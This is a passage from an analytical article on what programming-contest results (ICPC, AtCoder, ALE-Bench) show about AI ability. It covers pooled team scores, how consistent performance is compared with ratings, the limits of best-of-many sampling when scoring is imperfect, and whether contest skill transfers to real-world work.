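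No ICPC team solved Problem C, and the best team solved all the others, so pooling every team's solutions would not improve on its score. At AtCoder, nobody but the AI solved C or E. Tourist's 4,300 points can only have come from A, B and D, the only problems any human solved. Pooling raised the score from 7.5 to 10 in the imaginary contest because any entrant could solve any problem, but in these two finals no human entrant solved a problem that the best one missed.

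OpenAI's margin over all the human teams combined is better evidence of ability than first place alone. At the ICPC, that margin was one problem, Problem C, which none of the 417 students solved in five hours. However, the students worked in separate teams and may have left Problem C until last because it looked hard. A large group that shared its ideas could have done better. Comparing an entrant with the combined teams is useful even if the entrant does not win. Google's Gemini solved fewer problems than the best team, but Lin and Cheng point out that its solutions and the best human ones together covered all 12.

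### One first place and general skill

A contest result is also weak evidence of consistency, especially in an AHC, which has only one problem. Suppose one entrant's performance averages 1500 with a standard deviation of 600, and another's averages 2000 with a standard deviation of 200. If winning takes a performance of 2700, the first has a 2.3% chance in each contest and a 37% chance of winning at least one of 20. The second, who is better in most contests, has less than a 1% chance of winning even one of the 20. If a company reported only its system's best result, readers would have even less evidence of how consistent the system is.

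Imajuku and colleagues found such a pattern in ALE-Bench when they compared o4-mini-high, whose rating of 2104 put it in the top 12%, with people rated between 2050 and 2150.

| | Performance of 2400 or more | Performance of 1600 or more |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 5.0% of problems | 32.5% of problems |
| People rated 2050–2150 | 4.0% | 56.2% |

The model got excellent results slightly more often than people with its rating, but good results far less often. It reached 1600 on 13 of the 40 problems (32.5%), while a person with its rating would be expected to do so on 22 or 23. By that measure, it was closer to people rated between 1600 and 1700, who reached 1600 an average of 33.9% of the time.

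The rating hides this weakness because AtCoder designed it to encourage people to take risks and to discourage them from submitting only when they expect a high rank. That works reasonably well for people, but it overstates the ability of a model that is excellent at a few kinds of problem.

The high results do not seem to come from copying. An AtCoder organiser who knew the leading human solutions read all 12 AI programs that reached 2000 or more in the revision tests, and found none close enough to suggest plagiarism. Imajuku and colleagues also saw no clear drop in performance on contests held after the models' training data ended, though with only 40 problems they could have missed a small effect.

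OpenAI did well at the ICPC, the IOI and both AtCoder finals, which looks like stronger evidence of ability than a single first place. The ICPC and IOI results cover 18 problems in total, so they are much less likely than a heuristic contest result to depend on the model happening to suit one kind of problem. But OpenAI used different systems in these contests, which all took place within about a year of rapid improvement.

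### Work outside contests

Lin and Cheng say that the ICPC requires the same skills as designing drugs or microchips, but Ficek and colleagues warn that their own findings may not apply outside competitive programming. Best-of-many sampling depends heavily on how well someone can score the results.

Let r be the correlation between the scores and the true quality of the candidates. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of the top-scoring candidate is

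r × m_k

standard deviations above average, where m_k is the expected best of k independent draws. With 1,000 candidates, m_k is 3.24. A nearly perfect measure with r = 0.9 gives a gain of 2.9 standard deviations, while a vague judgement with r = 0.1 gives only 0.3. Someone who could reliably pick the better of just two candidates would gain 0.56, and so do better with two than the vague judge does with 1,000.

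Writing fast code for GPUs is close to the favourable case, because a computer can check the output and time each program in moments. In the protein-structure task described earlier, TTT-Discover's program took 12% less time than the fastest human one. To get this result, the system needed a reliable score, but it also had to build on its earlier programs and train the model on them.

Generating many answers helps less when there is no reliable way to pick out the correct one. *Large Language Monkeys*, by Brown and colleagues, reports that a small Llama model found the right answer at least once for 98% of the MATH problems, but majority voting, which picks the most common answer, levelled off at about 43%. Researchers can measure this gap because they have the correct answers. Business plans and research proposals have no answer key, so generating a thousand drafts may mostly give people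 more to read.

Many jobs fall between these cases. A drug candidate's effect can be measured, but a laboratory test costs far more than running a program for two seconds, so a team may be able to afford to test only dozens of candidates, while a contest scaffold tests thousands. Software tests are cheap to run, but they can miss faults that matter to users.

A contest judge also reports whether each submission is correct, which is information people rarely have at work. OpenAI's system needed nine submissions to solve its last ICPC problem, and the judge rejected the first eight. With only one submission per problem, it would have solved 11 problems, as many as the best human team, instead of 12.
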